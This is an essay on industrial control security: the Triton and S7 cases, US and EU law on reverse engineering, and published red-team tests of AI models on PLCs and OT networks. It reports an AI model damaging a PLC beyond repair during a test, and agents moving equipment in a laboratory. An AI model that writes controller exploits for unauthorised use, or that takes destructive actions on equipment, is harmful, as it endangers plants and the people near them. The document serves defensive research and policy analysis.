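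Building any of these tools required the kind of reverse engineering the attackers had done, and someone who wanted to repeat the attack could learn from the result. In this case the added danger was small because the malware was already in circulation. Miller's team had found samples on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files for scanning, and Nozomi warned that people with modest programming skills could adapt malware of this kind. By 2018 would-be attackers already had a working example, while most plants still had no way to detect it on their networks.

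The case for publishing a description of TriStation would have been weaker before the attack. Publishing one in 2016 would have helped defenders prepare for a threat that few of them expected, but it would also have saved the attackers some work. That is a reason to consider when an assistant helps and who receives the results first. It is a weaker reason to refuse outright, since the attackers managed without the description and the refinery had no detection tool.

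Some defences did not require understanding the protocol. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 signs of the intrusion before the final attack and judged 14 of them relatively easy to notice, including traffic from a well-known password-stealing tool. The laboratory estimates that noticing such signs could have cut the time needed to respond and understand the attack to under ten days, but this work took until November. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised owners to remove the physical key that sets whether Triconex controllers accept new programs, lock it away, and have an alarm sound if anyone turns it to the programming position. According to the indictment, staff at the refinery had left some controllers in that position.

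### How the S7 protocol became public

Siemens S7 PLCs are used in factories, power systems and waterworks. Outsiders worked out the S7 protocol because they wanted other software to exchange data with the controllers. The integrator on the packaging line needed to work out a protocol for the same reason.

An early result was libnodave, a free library by Thomas Hergenhahn. Its download page has a warning in capital letters about steam valves and hydraulic presses, and makes users responsible for ensuring that nobody is injured or killed. It also warns that a faulty program may change values when the user expects it only to read them. Davide Nardella later wrote Snap7, another free library. He announced it on a forum for PLC programmers, where he said it allowed "the full integration of a PC into a PLC chain" and asked for criticism and bug reports.

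Other developers built on both. The python-snap7 project page, *Python wrapper for the snap7 library*, presents code for using Snap7 from the programming language Python. The page includes thanks to Nardella, Hergenhahn and the developer of an S7 plugin for Wireshark, a free program that engineers and defenders use to inspect network traffic. The Python version has been public since October 2013. By 2025, it had 714 stars (bookmarks from other developers) and 251 forks (copies that others can change). These numbers are a rough sign of interest and do not show how many plants run the code.

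Siemens itself has directed customers to such work. Its *SIMATIC IOT2000 S7-Communication* (2016) shows customers how to read values from an S7 controller and save them on a small industrial computer, using an open component from outside developers. It warns that the method requires a setting that opens the controller to other applications, and tells customers to consider the security implications. A manufacturer would be unlikely to recommend an outside component if it thought the main use was attack. The example also correctly identifies the danger as whatever else can reach the controller once the owner has opened it.

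More recently, an AI assistant has helped with this lawful work. *Pure Python S7 Protocol Implementation* (gijzelaerr, 2025) proposed replacing the Snap7 code inside the Python library python-snap7 with a new implementation of the protocol. The library's maintainer, gijzelaerr, had developed it with the help of Claude, Anthropic's assistant. He owned no PLC, so he asked for volunteers with real controllers to test it. The rewrite was released as python-snap7 3.0, which is easier to install because it no longer depends on the older code. A rule that an assistant should help only people who own the equipment would have excluded him, although his code replaced something anyone could already download.

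### The August 2026 advisory

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) issued a warning with CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that hackers were using AI to generate attack scripts (short programs) against S7 controllers in the United States. The scripts drew on public information about the controllers, Snap7 and Snap7's Python version. The scripts could read and change a controller's memory and program, and the hackers disguised them as legitimate monitoring tools.

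The most targeted sectors were critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The agencies believe the activity was probably reconnaissance. They think the hackers were refining their tools against particular models and reading data to understand their targets, in preparation for changes that could later disrupt a plant. The advisory reports no disruption from these scripts. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, pointed out that it also does not attribute them to any country or group.

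The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools for industrial equipment. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests OT security, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time", and that this time is shrinking too. Both statements are credible, since current models can easily write a short program around a well-known library. But the agencies don't name an AI model, explain how they recognised the scripts as AI-generated, or estimate how long the same hackers would have needed without AI. The advisory is good evidence that attackers use AI this way, but it can't show how much it helped them.

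Siemens, by contrast, said it had seen no increase in attacks and no unknown flaws in its industrial products. According to TechCentral.ie, it also said that the hackers were using new techniques against possible misconfigurations it had covered in a July notice. The two accounts can both be true, because Siemens does not run its customers' plants and may not notice when hackers quietly read data from a badly configured controller. The agencies may also have intelligence that they left out of a public document.

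The campaign that used AI-written scripts had not yet caused known physical effects, but attacks on other manufacturers' equipment that summer had. TechInformed describes a July alert in which the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency said that water utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks on Rockwell controllers connected to the internet, with effects that included flooding and loss of water pressure. By early August, according to Greig, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions that allegedly involved Iranian hackers. TechInformed attributes these incidents to internet exposure and to similar network setups from outside suppliers, and mentions no role for AI, so the attacks with known physical effects did not obviously depend on AI-written scripts.

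### What the AI added to a free library

Refusing to explain S7 would have protected very little, because the library already implemented the protocol and the hackers could use it without understanding a single message. According to TechInformed, they needed a library anyone can download and "a model to write the glue code". Refusing to explain TriStation in 2016 would have kept something from an attacker, because no public description existed. How much an explanation of a protocol helps an attacker can therefore depend heavily on what other people have published, which an assistant with a search engine can often check.

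But published knowledge covers only part of what the hackers wanted. According to the agencies, the AI-generated scripts were also meant to gain entry, obtain passwords and disable controllers. An ordinary data-logging project needs none of these. An assistant could freely help someone read a production count through a public library and still decline to write a program that uses known flaws to break into controllers. That refusal would hinder some honest testers, but far fewer people than refusing all S7 work would.

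Nobody can now withdraw the S7 libraries, because developers hold hundreds of copies and independent versions keep appearing. One of these, otfabric's *go-s7comm* (2026), for the programming language Go, had a release on 30 July, less than three weeks before the advisory. If the main projects closed, the hackers would keep the copies they had, and mostly people who install software openly and need updates would lose access.

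A critic could accept this and still argue that the developers should never have published the libraries. The advisory offers some support for that view. It first calls the code "open source industrial automation libraries", but its conclusion refers to "accessible exploitation libraries". The libraries plainly saved the hackers some reverse engineering, and they have done the same for everyone who has used them since, including people who could not have done that work themselves. Without them, a hacker would have had to work out the protocol or get an AI model to do it, which is harder than asking for a script that uses the libraries.

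Reverse-engineered S7 tools have also been used lawfully for more than ten years. Companies have connected old controllers to new software, Siemens has pointed customers to an open component, and defenders have been able to read S7 traffic with the Wireshark plugin. No one has counted these benefits, and counting users wouldn't show whether they outweigh the harm, because one successful attack on a waterworks could do more harm than a great many data loggers do good. The decisive point seems to be that owners can deal with the attack without giving up the benefit. A plant that takes its controller off the internet is out of reach of these scripts and can still use the library inside its own network. Without the library, a capable attacker would be delayed by some weeks, but the plant would lose the connection it needs.

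### Attack tools that pass for monitoring tools

The hackers' disguise works because monitoring and reconnaissance programs both connect to a controller at intervals and read values from it. Both can use the same library, which also includes the functions for changing values. The agencies believe these hackers were reading values to work out what to change later.

The agencies therefore tell owners to judge such programs mainly by their circumstances. A Python program that uses the library is suspicious on a computer where no engineer has approved it. So is a connection at night or from an unexpected country, or a controller change that matches no work order. These are good tests for a plant owner, who knows which computers belong to the engineers and when maintenance is due. An assistant has none of this information when a stranger asks it for a program to log tank levels. It might write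 the same code for a water utility as for someone mapping that utility's equipment.

An assistant could write a program that only reads data. This would make an honest user less likely to change something by accident, though libnodave's warning shows that even this protection can fail. It would do less to stop a hacker, who could add the write function using the library's documentation. A request to disguise the program as another company's monitoring product is harder to justify, because a utility has no evident need to deceive its own security staff.

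### Controllers that anyone could reach

Both groups of attackers relied on poor protection as well as on the protocol. At Petro Rabigh, the firewall gave poor protection and the controllers were left open to new programs. In the 2026 attacks, the S7 controllers were reachable from the internet. Some ran outdated software, and others had default passwords or hardly any access control. The agencies mainly advise taking controllers off the internet, installing updates and strengthening access control, which all help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

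Better protection might not have stopped the Saudi attack. The attackers were patient and had a previously unknown flaw in the controller to exploit. A sound firewall would have blocked the route they used, but with that much time they might have found another. The S7 hackers, as far as the advisory describes them, were searching for controllers that were already exposed, so an owner who fixed the exposure would probably no longer have been a target.

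Many owners do not know they have anything to fix. Proctor told Greig that the exposure often comes from an outside supplier, and the agencies warn that integrators and service companies may have remote access that the plant's owner has forgotten or never knew about. The agencies ask owners to pass the advisory to those companies. Integrators also have some of the best reasons to ask an assistant for help with S7, but a gateway that works perfectly can still leave a pump controller open to the internet. When an assistant helps build one, it can explain what else the connection lets in, as Siemens did in its 2016 example. It can also ask how the customer will reach the gateway from outside the plant, and suggest a safer arrangement if the answer is an open internet connection.

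## What the law permits: the 2024 DMCA exemptions and the European rules

An integrator can break the law by reverse-engineering a protocol to build a safe gateway, while a researcher can lawfully learn how to stop thousands of pumps. In the United States, much depends on whether they bypassed a digital lock. European law gives more weight to their purpose, and since 2025 it has also given owners a right to some machine data without any reverse engineering.

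### Section 1201 and its permanent exceptions

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998, prohibits people from circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes decrypting the work, or bypassing or deactivating the measure, without the copyright owner's permission. Software is a copyrighted work, so the ban can apply to a password on a PLC. A factory that owns the PLC usually doesn't own the copyright in its software, so it can't give itself permission.

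Two of the act's permanent exceptions matter for industrial protocols. The exception for reverse engineering lets a lawful user of a program bypass a lock on part of it to make an independently written program work with it. The user may look only for information that interoperability requires and that was not already readily available, and the work must not otherwise infringe copyright. The packaging line seems to fit, because its owner bought the old PLC, the labeller runs separately written software, and the manufacturer closed without leaving a manual.

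Still, one American court refused this exception to people who had reverse-engineered a protocol. In *Davidson v. Jung* (2005), volunteers had worked out the undocumented protocol of Battle.net, the game company Blizzard's online service, and written a free server that players could use instead. Their server did not check whether a player's copy of the game was genuine, so pirated copies worked on it. The appeals court held that the exception did not apply. It also enforced licence terms that barred the volunteers from reverse-engineering the software. An integrator has a better case, since a labelling machine doesn't help anyone use pirated software, but a court could still enforce a similar clause in the PLC's licence.

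The exception for security testing requires permission from the owner or operator of the computer under test. Whether it applies also depends partly on what the testers do with their results, including whether they share them with the software's developer. A firm hired by a waterworks to test its pump controllers can rely on this exception. Someone studying a product in general, with no client, has a weaker claim to it and would look to the temporary exemptions instead.

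### How the temporary exemptions work

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can lift the ban for particular classes of works, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), which contains the Register's advice for the latest round, explains that the evidence must show the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses of the works over the next three years. "Mere inconveniences" and individual cases are not enough. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

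An activity can be legal without an exemption. In 2024 the Register also declined to exempt research into the trustworthiness of generative AI, partly because such research probably did not violate section 1201. She warned that an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar work without one was unlawful. An assistant would make this mistake if it found no mention of PLCs in the list of exemptions and concluded that the law forbids reverse-engineering them.

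### The request to exempt industrial repair

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and iFixit, which sells repair parts and publishes repair guides, asked for an exemption for repairing "commercial industrial equipment". The Register had turned down a similar request in 2021 for lack of evidence. This time the petitioners supplied four examples: commercial food preparation equipment, construction machinery, PLCs, and the servers and storage systems that large organisations use. They conceded that the class was "unusually broad" but argued that the owners all had the same problem, a lock that kept them from reading fault information while an idle machine cost them anything from hundreds to millions of dollars a day.

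The petitioners' PLC example resembles the packaging line. An integrator programs a PLC, protects it with a password and sells the whole system. Years later, the integrator has gone out of business, or the only administrator who knew the password has left. The petitioners cited PLC users who had described such problems on internet forums, and said that a controller that breaks after the password is lost becomes unusable.

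Opponents mostly argued that the request was too broad. ITI and TechNet (2024), two technology trade associations that met with the Copyright Office alongside Cisco, IBM and others, argued that the equipment had too little in common to form one class. The National Association of Manufacturers said that PLC users don't have to set a password and have many ways to recover a lost one. Other opponents said that owners could rely on warranties and service agreements.

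Safety came up less than one might expect. Associated Equipment Distributors, which represents construction machinery dealers, warned that faulty repairs could have significant environmental and safety consequences. At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), a representative of entertainment trade groups said that manufacturers design industrial equipment to be secure, unlike much consumer equipment, and worried that circumvention could compromise that security. As a general description, this is hard to reconcile with the OT:ICEFALL findings. The distributors had the better argument, even though dealers earn money from repairs, because a badly repaired excavator can injure people who didn't choose who repaired it. But so can a badly repaired car, and the Librarian has exempted car repair since 2015.

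The Register also has to consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce. NTIA's letter, *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), recommended a broader class than the Register accepted. The Justice Department's antitrust division and the Federal Trade Commission filed a joint comment supporting the petitioners.

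### Why the Register recommended only food equipment

The Register agreed with the petitioners that repairing commercial and industrial equipment is likely to be fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. A repairer uses the software to restore a machine, which is a different purpose from running it. The software is functional rather than expressive, and most of it has no market apart from the machine. This reasoning covers only repairs that return the equipment to its original specifications, or to changed specifications authorised for that device.

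She then rejected the single broad class because a handful of examples could not represent all industrial equipment. By contrast, more than 2,500 people had submitted comments supporting the vehicle exemption. She also thought that manufacturers might license some industrial software separately from the machine, which could change the effect on the market. So she considered the four examples one at a time.

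The evidence was strongest for food equipment. Restaurant owners could often diagnose a broken soft-serve ice cream machine only through a locked service menu. The fault was common enough to make the news, and one attempt to bypass the locks led to a lawsuit. When the Office asked for more evidence after the hearing, the petitioners added espresso machines, ovens and refrigerators. The Register recommended an exemption for "retail-level" commercial food preparation equipment but left out factory-scale food machinery because nobody had shown that the ban affected its owners. For construction machinery, the petitioners seemed to want the manufacturers' separate diagnostic tools rather than access to software inside the machine.

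The Register called the PLC evidence "inconclusive". Users often set the passwords themselves to protect their equipment. The petitioners had cited a Siemens S7 model whose password they said nobody could reset, but opponents found an online support guide explaining how to reset it. This hurt their case, although a reset would help an owner without a backup only if it left the controller's program intact, and the Register did not discuss whether it would. She had found earlier in her analysis that the ban does limit PLC repair, but she did not have enough evidence that it was harming users on the scale the test requires.

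The Librarian followed her advice, and the exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024). The Register of Copyrights recorded the safety objection but did not have to weigh it for PLCs, because the request had already failed on the evidence. The result is therefore not an official judgment that PLC repair is too dangerous. She also stressed that refusing an exemption is not a judgment on the merits of the activity. Better evidence may be hard to find, since few plant owners will want to announce that they are locked out of a controller that runs their production line.

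Even if the petitioners had won everything they asked for, the packaging line's owner would still have needed the permanent exception for interoperability. Connecting a labeller adds a function that the PLC never had, which falls outside the Register's definition of repair.

### Conditions for security research

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to prohibition against circumvention*, the regulation that lists the temporary exemptions, includes one for good-faith security research. It covers software on any kind of device, PLCs included, under these conditions:

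- The researcher works on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer or network whose owner or operator has authorised the work.
- The sole purpose is to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith.
- The researcher works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- The researcher uses the results primarily to make that class of devices, or its users, safer or more secure, and does not use or keep them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement.

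A researcher who buys a second-hand PLC and tests it on a bench can meet all of these conditions, but someone who tries the same technique on a working plant without permission can't. The Register would be slow to relax the ownership or permission requirement. When supporters of AI research asked for an exemption without it, she wrote that she would have "significant reservations" about authorising work on other people's servers.

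The exemption is stricter than a rule based only on ownership, which would let someone experiment with a controller while it was running a boiler. But nobody can check the last condition when the work begins, which was also the problem with Midnight Blue. The exemption does not require coordinated disclosure, so a researcher could comply with it and still publish a flaw that manufacturers need two years to fix.

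The exemption gives no protection against other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Even if a user correctly tells an assistant that the DMCA allows their research, the research may still be a crime under another law.

### The next round

The current exemptions last until October 2027. On 28 October 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing all but one of them until October 2030 (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Gayed (2026) reported in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, a newsletter for investors, that the security research exemption is among those she intends to recommend renewing. Public Knowledge and iFixit had petitioned to renew the exemption for food equipment.

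The exception is medical device repair. Manufacturers opposed its renewal, so the Office will treat it as a new request and take fresh evidence. Their main argument, according to Gayed, is that the software for servicing a device is a separate work from the software for treating patients, with its own locks and licence. The manufacturers had lost in court only weeks earlier, when a federal appeals court ruled that repairing medical devices is fair use, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*.

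The dispute matters to owners of industrial equipment. The Register already suspected in 2024 that manufacturers license some industrial software separately. If the Office now accepts that servicing software is a different work with its own market, a future request for an exemption covering PLCs will be harder to win.

The Office has grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, one of which covers repair. Supporters must submit evidence by 7 December 2026, opponents by 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March, with hearings in the spring. Anyone who wants an exemption for PLCs will need more evidence than the forum posts that were judged insufficient in 2024.

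### Who may supply the tool

Section 1201 also contains two bans on supplying tools. The Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains that one covers products and services for getting past locks that control access to a work, and the other covers those for getting past locks that prevent copying and similar uses. The Librarian cannot make exceptions to either ban. A restaurant owner may therefore unlock an ice cream machine, but a company may not sell the owner a device for doing it.

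This leaves few people able to use the food exemption. iFixit complains in *Victory Is Sweet We Can Now Fix McDonald's Ice Cream Machines* that most franchise owners and independent repair shops lack the expertise to write their own unlocking tool, which makes the exemption "largely theoretical" for many small businesses. iFixit would like to sell such tools, but its description of the problem seems accurate.

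An AI assistant could supply the missing expertise. If the restaurant owner asks it for an unlocking program and runs the result, it is unclear whether the owner has made a tool or the company behind the assistant has provided one. No court appears to have decided this.

The ban applies to a technology, product or service that is primarily designed for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for circumvention. A general-purpose assistant fits none of these descriptions, and its operator could compare it to general-purpose programming tools. A copyright owner could answer that the relevant product is the finished unlocking program, which has only one use, and that the operator provided it on request and for money. The operator's case would be weaker if it advertised the assistant for unlocking equipment, and stronger if the assistant had only explained what a piece of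 code does and left the equipment's owner to write the program.

The permanent exceptions are more generous. The U.S. Copyright Office notes that they can cover tools as well as the act of circumvention. The interoperability exception lets a person develop tools to get past a lock and, within limits, share them with others for the same purpose. An assistant that helps the integrator connect the labeller therefore has a stronger legal position than one that helps a restaurant unlock an oven, though a mistake with the conveyor belt is more likely to hurt someone.

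### Protocols with no lock

Much of the work in the earlier cases may fall outside section 1201, which bans circumventing a measure only if it controls access to a copyrighted work. The integrator who records messages between an unauthenticated PLC and its control panel bypasses no such measure. The messages contain carton counts and commands, which are hardly copyrighted works, and American copyright does not protect a method of operation in any case.

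Courts have also limited the ban where a lock does exist. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer maker used an electronic check to keep out other companies' toner cartridges. The appeals court found that the check did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program directly from its memory. OT:ICEFALL found that some PLCs check a password only in the engineer's own software, and a similar argument might apply to them. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), another court allowed a universal remote control for garage doors because using it had no connection to copyright infringement. A third court rejected that reasoning in 2010, so the outcome can depend on where the case is heard.

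Three other kinds of law apply even when section 1201 does not. The first is contract law. A licence may forbid reverse engineering, as it did in *Davidson v. Jung*, and the Librarian's exemptions do not release anyone from a contract. But someone who buys a controller second-hand may never have agreed to the licence, and the owner of a fifteen-year-old production line may no longer know what the company signed.

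Trade secret law generally allows reverse engineering. A manufacturer can treat an unpublished protocol as a trade secret and sue anyone who obtains it by improper means, such as theft or breach of a confidentiality agreement. But under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not an improper means, and the Supreme Court took the same view of state trade secret law in 1974. The manufacturer therefore has no trade secret claim against an outsider who buys the product and works out the protocol honestly, and once the outsider publishes the result, there is no secret left to protect. The manufacturer may have a claim if the same description comes from a confidential manual that a former employee kept. An assistant can sometimes tell where the information came from, as when a user uploads a manual marked confidential.

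Computer misuse law applies to what someone does with knowledge of a protocol. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access and, separately, sending a command that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. A person who stops a stranger's conveyor belt may therefore commit a crime without bypassing any security measure. The EU's 2013 minimum rules on illegal access are narrower. They apply where the intruder infringes a security measure, and an unauthenticated PLC may not have one. The 2013 rules also make serious interference with a system a separate offence, and member states may go further.

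### The European rules on decompilation

Under the EU's Software Directive, adopted in 1991 and consolidated in 2009, copyright does not protect the ideas behind a program, including those behind its interfaces. To work out those ideas, anyone entitled to use a program may observe, study and test it while running it normally. This covers much of what an integrator does when recording an old PLC's messages.

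Decompiling is more intrusive because it involves copying the code. The directive allows it without permission only if it is indispensable for making an independently created program interoperate with others. The person doing it must also have a right to use the program, or act for someone who does. The information must not already be readily available, and the person may decompile only the parts of the program that interoperability requires.

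These conditions resemble those of the American exception. However, EU law voids any licence term that forbids decompiling a program for interoperability or studying it in normal use, while a US court may enforce such a term. A German integrator whose licence forbids all reverse engineering can therefore do work that might put an American competitor in breach of contract.

European law is stricter about how people use what they learn from decompiling. Someone who decompiles a program for interoperability may not use the information for any other purpose, or share it unless the interoperability of the new program requires it. An integrator who finds a serious flaw while decompiling can't simply rely on the same provision to publish it. The directive has no separate exception for security research, so researchers have to rely on the right to study a program or the right to correct errors. Newag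 is contesting the right to correct errors in its Warsaw lawsuit.

The directive is more lenient on tools than section 1201. It requires member states to act against people who circulate, or hold for commercial purposes, a tool whose "sole intended purpose" is to remove a program's protection without authorisation. A tool with another real use is not covered. An AI assistant has other uses, but a program it writes on request may not, so the legal status of AI-written tools is uncertain in Europe as well as in the United States.

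### What the Data Act adds

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, could make some reverse engineering unnecessary. It gives the user of a connected product, whether a household or a factory, a right to the data the product generates. If the user can't read the data directly, the company that holds it must provide it free of charge in a common machine-readable format, along with the information needed to interpret it. Products that go on sale after 12 September 2026 must make the data directly accessible where this is relevant and technically feasible.

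For someone who only wants to read values, asking the manufacturer for the data is much safer than working out a protocol, and an assistant could suggest this before offering to decode anything. A production manager who needs belt speeds for a report, for example, can write to the manufacturer. The right to the data has limits. The parties may agree to restrict access where it could undermine a product's legally required security and seriously endanger people. A manufacturer can insist on measures to protect its trade secrets and, in exceptional cases, refuse access. Users may not exploit gaps in the manufacturer's technical protections to get the data.

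But the Data Act does little for the packaging line. The manufacturer has closed, so there may be nobody to ask, and the PLC is too old for the design rules to apply. The act also gives a right to data rather than to control, so it would not help the labeller stop the belt.

### Lawful work and safe work

Copyright law protects people who write software. It wasn't designed to prevent industrial accidents, so it is a poor guide for an assistant judging how dangerous a request is. In the United States, it can be lawful to buy and study a safety controller, as Nozomi's researchers did after Triton, even though what they learn applies to every plant with the same model.

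Conversely, a request may be unlawful but pose little danger. Suppose a bakery's integrator has gone bankrupt, and the bakery asks for help bypassing the password on its own PLC so that it can slow a conveyor belt below the original setting. The PLC is disconnected on a bench, and a qualified engineer will test the change before the line restarts. Bypassing the password may well violate section 1201, since the Librarian has granted no exemption for PLCs and the change is not a repair, but it endangers almost nobody. The same change would probably be lawful if the integrator had never set a password, though it would be no safer.

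Legality still matters to an assistant's operator, which can be sued and has good reason not to help users break the law. Some legal conditions also matter for safety. Even if the security research exemption did not exist, it would be worth asking whether the researcher owns the device or has permission, and whether the work takes place where it can't hurt anyone. An assistant usually doesn't know which country's law applies, what the licence says or whether the user agreed to it, but it has a better chance of finding out whether the controller is on a test bench or running a boiler.

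## What AI models have done in published tests on industrial equipment

For a waterworks, whether an assistant's help is legal matters less than how much it adds. Researchers have begun to test this on real equipment, and the results look contradictory. In September 2026 Forescout, the company behind OT:ICEFALL, reported that Claude had needed heavy expert guidance to adapt one attack to one PLC, and had then destroyed the PLC. Six weeks later, news came that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, had reached and moved equipment within minutes in an industrial laboratory run by the consulting firm Booz Allen.

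### Moving an attack from one controller to another

Forescout already had a working attack on one PLC made by WAGO. The attack used a publicly known flaw to let an outsider run a program on the PLC without a password. The researchers tested whether Claude could adapt it to a similar WAGO model. They gave Claude the original attack, the second PLC, a copy of its built-in software and common tools for studying programs. Neither Claude nor the researchers had the software's human-readable source code or could watch the software as it ran. The researchers do not mention any refusals, although they openly asked for a working attack.

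A researcher worked alongside Claude throughout. The first model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, initially identified a different weakness from the one the researchers had in mind. It may be a previously unreported flaw, and they set it aside to study separately. In a later session, Claude misread the software and produced an attack that did not work, though its notes helped in the next session. With the researcher's corrections, Claude then crashed the PLC. The crash showed that the flaw was present, but crashing a device is much easier than making it run a chosen program.

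For the harder part, the researchers switched to Claude Opus 4.6, which could take in about five times as much material at once. They told it to ask for help when it was unsure and showed it where the flaw was in the software. Claude still spent much of its time on wrong explanations and unrelated code. This final stage cost $535.74 in usage fees and took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days. Neither figure includes the earlier sessions, and the fees don't include the researcher's pay. After overcoming the main obstacle, Claude produced two working demonstrations within 12 minutes. Each only made the PLC send a signal over the network.

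The researchers then tried to extend the attack into a program for controlling the PLC remotely. One of Claude's attempts permanently damaged the PLC. Forescout acknowledges that, without AI, the same researcher might have done the original job faster, more cheaply, and without damaging the PLC.

Forescout sells network monitoring and would gain from a more alarming result, so this admission deserves some weight. But it is an opinion, since nobody tried the same job without Claude. The person guiding Claude worked for the company that had built the original attack, and Claude may have been no help to such an expert, or even a hindrance. A beginner might have gained more from whatever Claude could do alone, but could not have supplied the corrections that this attempt depended on.

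Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reported the study on 1 September and noted that water utilities use such PLCs. The term "frontier AI" in the headline slightly overstates what was tested, because Forescout gives Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of frontier models and used neither.

The ruined PLC also shows a risk to honest users. Forescout considers an authorised agent making a mistake on physical equipment a more immediate risk than an AI agent deciding on its own to attack a controller. The owner of the packaging line has one old PLC and no supplier. If the owner let an assistant experiment on it, a single bad attempt could end production. An assistant could reasonably explain such a PLC's software in full and still insist on a spare device before testing anything.

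### Sixteen minutes in an isolated laboratory

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) described the Booz Allen test on 14 October. On an isolated laboratory OT network, the agents met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a compromised point at the network's edge to the industrial control network.

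The Triton intruders spent four months on one refinery, compared with 16 minutes here, but they were planning covert damage, which is far harder than getting a machine to move. The 16 minutes also cover only the move from the network's edge to the control network. An attacker on the internet would first have to get into the network.

The perfect score may mean that the agents are very capable or that the scenarios were easy. Either way, the test did not find the limit of what the agents can do. Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to ExecutiveBiz, it introduced a product in August that plants false trails in a network to lead AI attackers away from valuable systems. That is no reason to dismiss the test, but a plant owner should want to know how closely the laboratory resembled a real plant before relying on the 16-minute figure.

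### Why the two results differ

The models probably account for much of the difference. Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which newer models had overtaken by the time it published. In a summary, Townsend credits the Booz Allen result to "frontier super intelligence", which suggests the newest models available but doesn't identify a specific one.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran three OpenAI models on the same simulated network, Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models in its title broke into the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was also cheaper and faster than GPT-6 Astra, with a median of $168 and 15.4 hours against $429 and 42.6 hours, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz,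 2026). If industrial tasks follow a similar pattern, Forescout's result from one generation of models would be a poor guide to the next.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls Zero Energy an "enterprise network", and Zorz describes the office, management and research systems of a fictional company. Despite its name, the test does not cover energy equipment. The models used some protocol analysis, but their goal was administrative control of the research computers. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The result is therefore strong evidence of progress between models, but only indirect evidence about PLCs and pumps.

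AISI has an industrial range called Cooling Tower. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to pass it, in three of ten attempts. The same version completed an office-network range in six of ten. The Cooling Tower result falls between Forescout's struggle and Booz Allen's perfect score. A three-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try again unnoticed, but in a working plant a failed attempt may stop the process and bring engineers to investigate, as at Petro Rabigh.

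The tasks also differed. Claude had to make one closed device run a foreign program, and small mistakes crashed the device. Booz Allen's agents had to cross a network and operate equipment. Forescout notes that attackers have often been able to avoid breaking into the device itself, because they can manipulate PLCs through the protocols that engineers use. If the laboratory's controllers accepted commands without authentication, as many PLCs do, the agents could have moved equipment without doing anything as hard as Forescout's task. AI may therefore already be quick at reaching and operating poorly protected equipment but still clumsy at breaking into devices. Forescout expects break-ins to take fewer resources too, which would weaken an owner's excuse for leaving a flaw unrepaired because it looks hard to exploit.

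Human help is the hardest part of these tests to compare. Forescout's researcher stepped in during the work, so that help is easy to see. People can also help by building tools for an agent beforehand, as researchers did for Claude Sonnet 4 in an attack simulation from the summer of 2025 that Anthropic described. When one of the tools failed, Claude switched on its own to another known technique with the same purpose.

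Booz Allen considers this kind of setup essential to the threat. *The Offensive Frontier*, its August 2026 report on AI attackers, says that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk". According to ExecutiveBiz, the company argued that models short of the frontier can cause real harm when they have attack software, memory and autonomy. To the extent that the October agents had such a setup, people had contributed expertise before the 16 minutes began. A criminal would have to build or obtain the same setup, but could then reuse it at other plants.

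### Working out an unknown protocol

Neither experiment shows whether AI could do the integrator's job on the packaging line. In Forescout's test, the flaw was in a standard file-transfer service, and the undocumented part was the PLC's own software. Booz Allen's agents faced "unfamiliar" industrial systems, but those systems may still have had public manuals. The scores on Cooling Tower also don't show whether the model had to work out a protocol that nobody had described.

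Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* reports that the company's AI system finished in the top ten of a 2025 industrial hacking contest organised by Dragos. The contest included protocol reverse engineering, but the industrial protocols that Alias Robotics names are all published standards.

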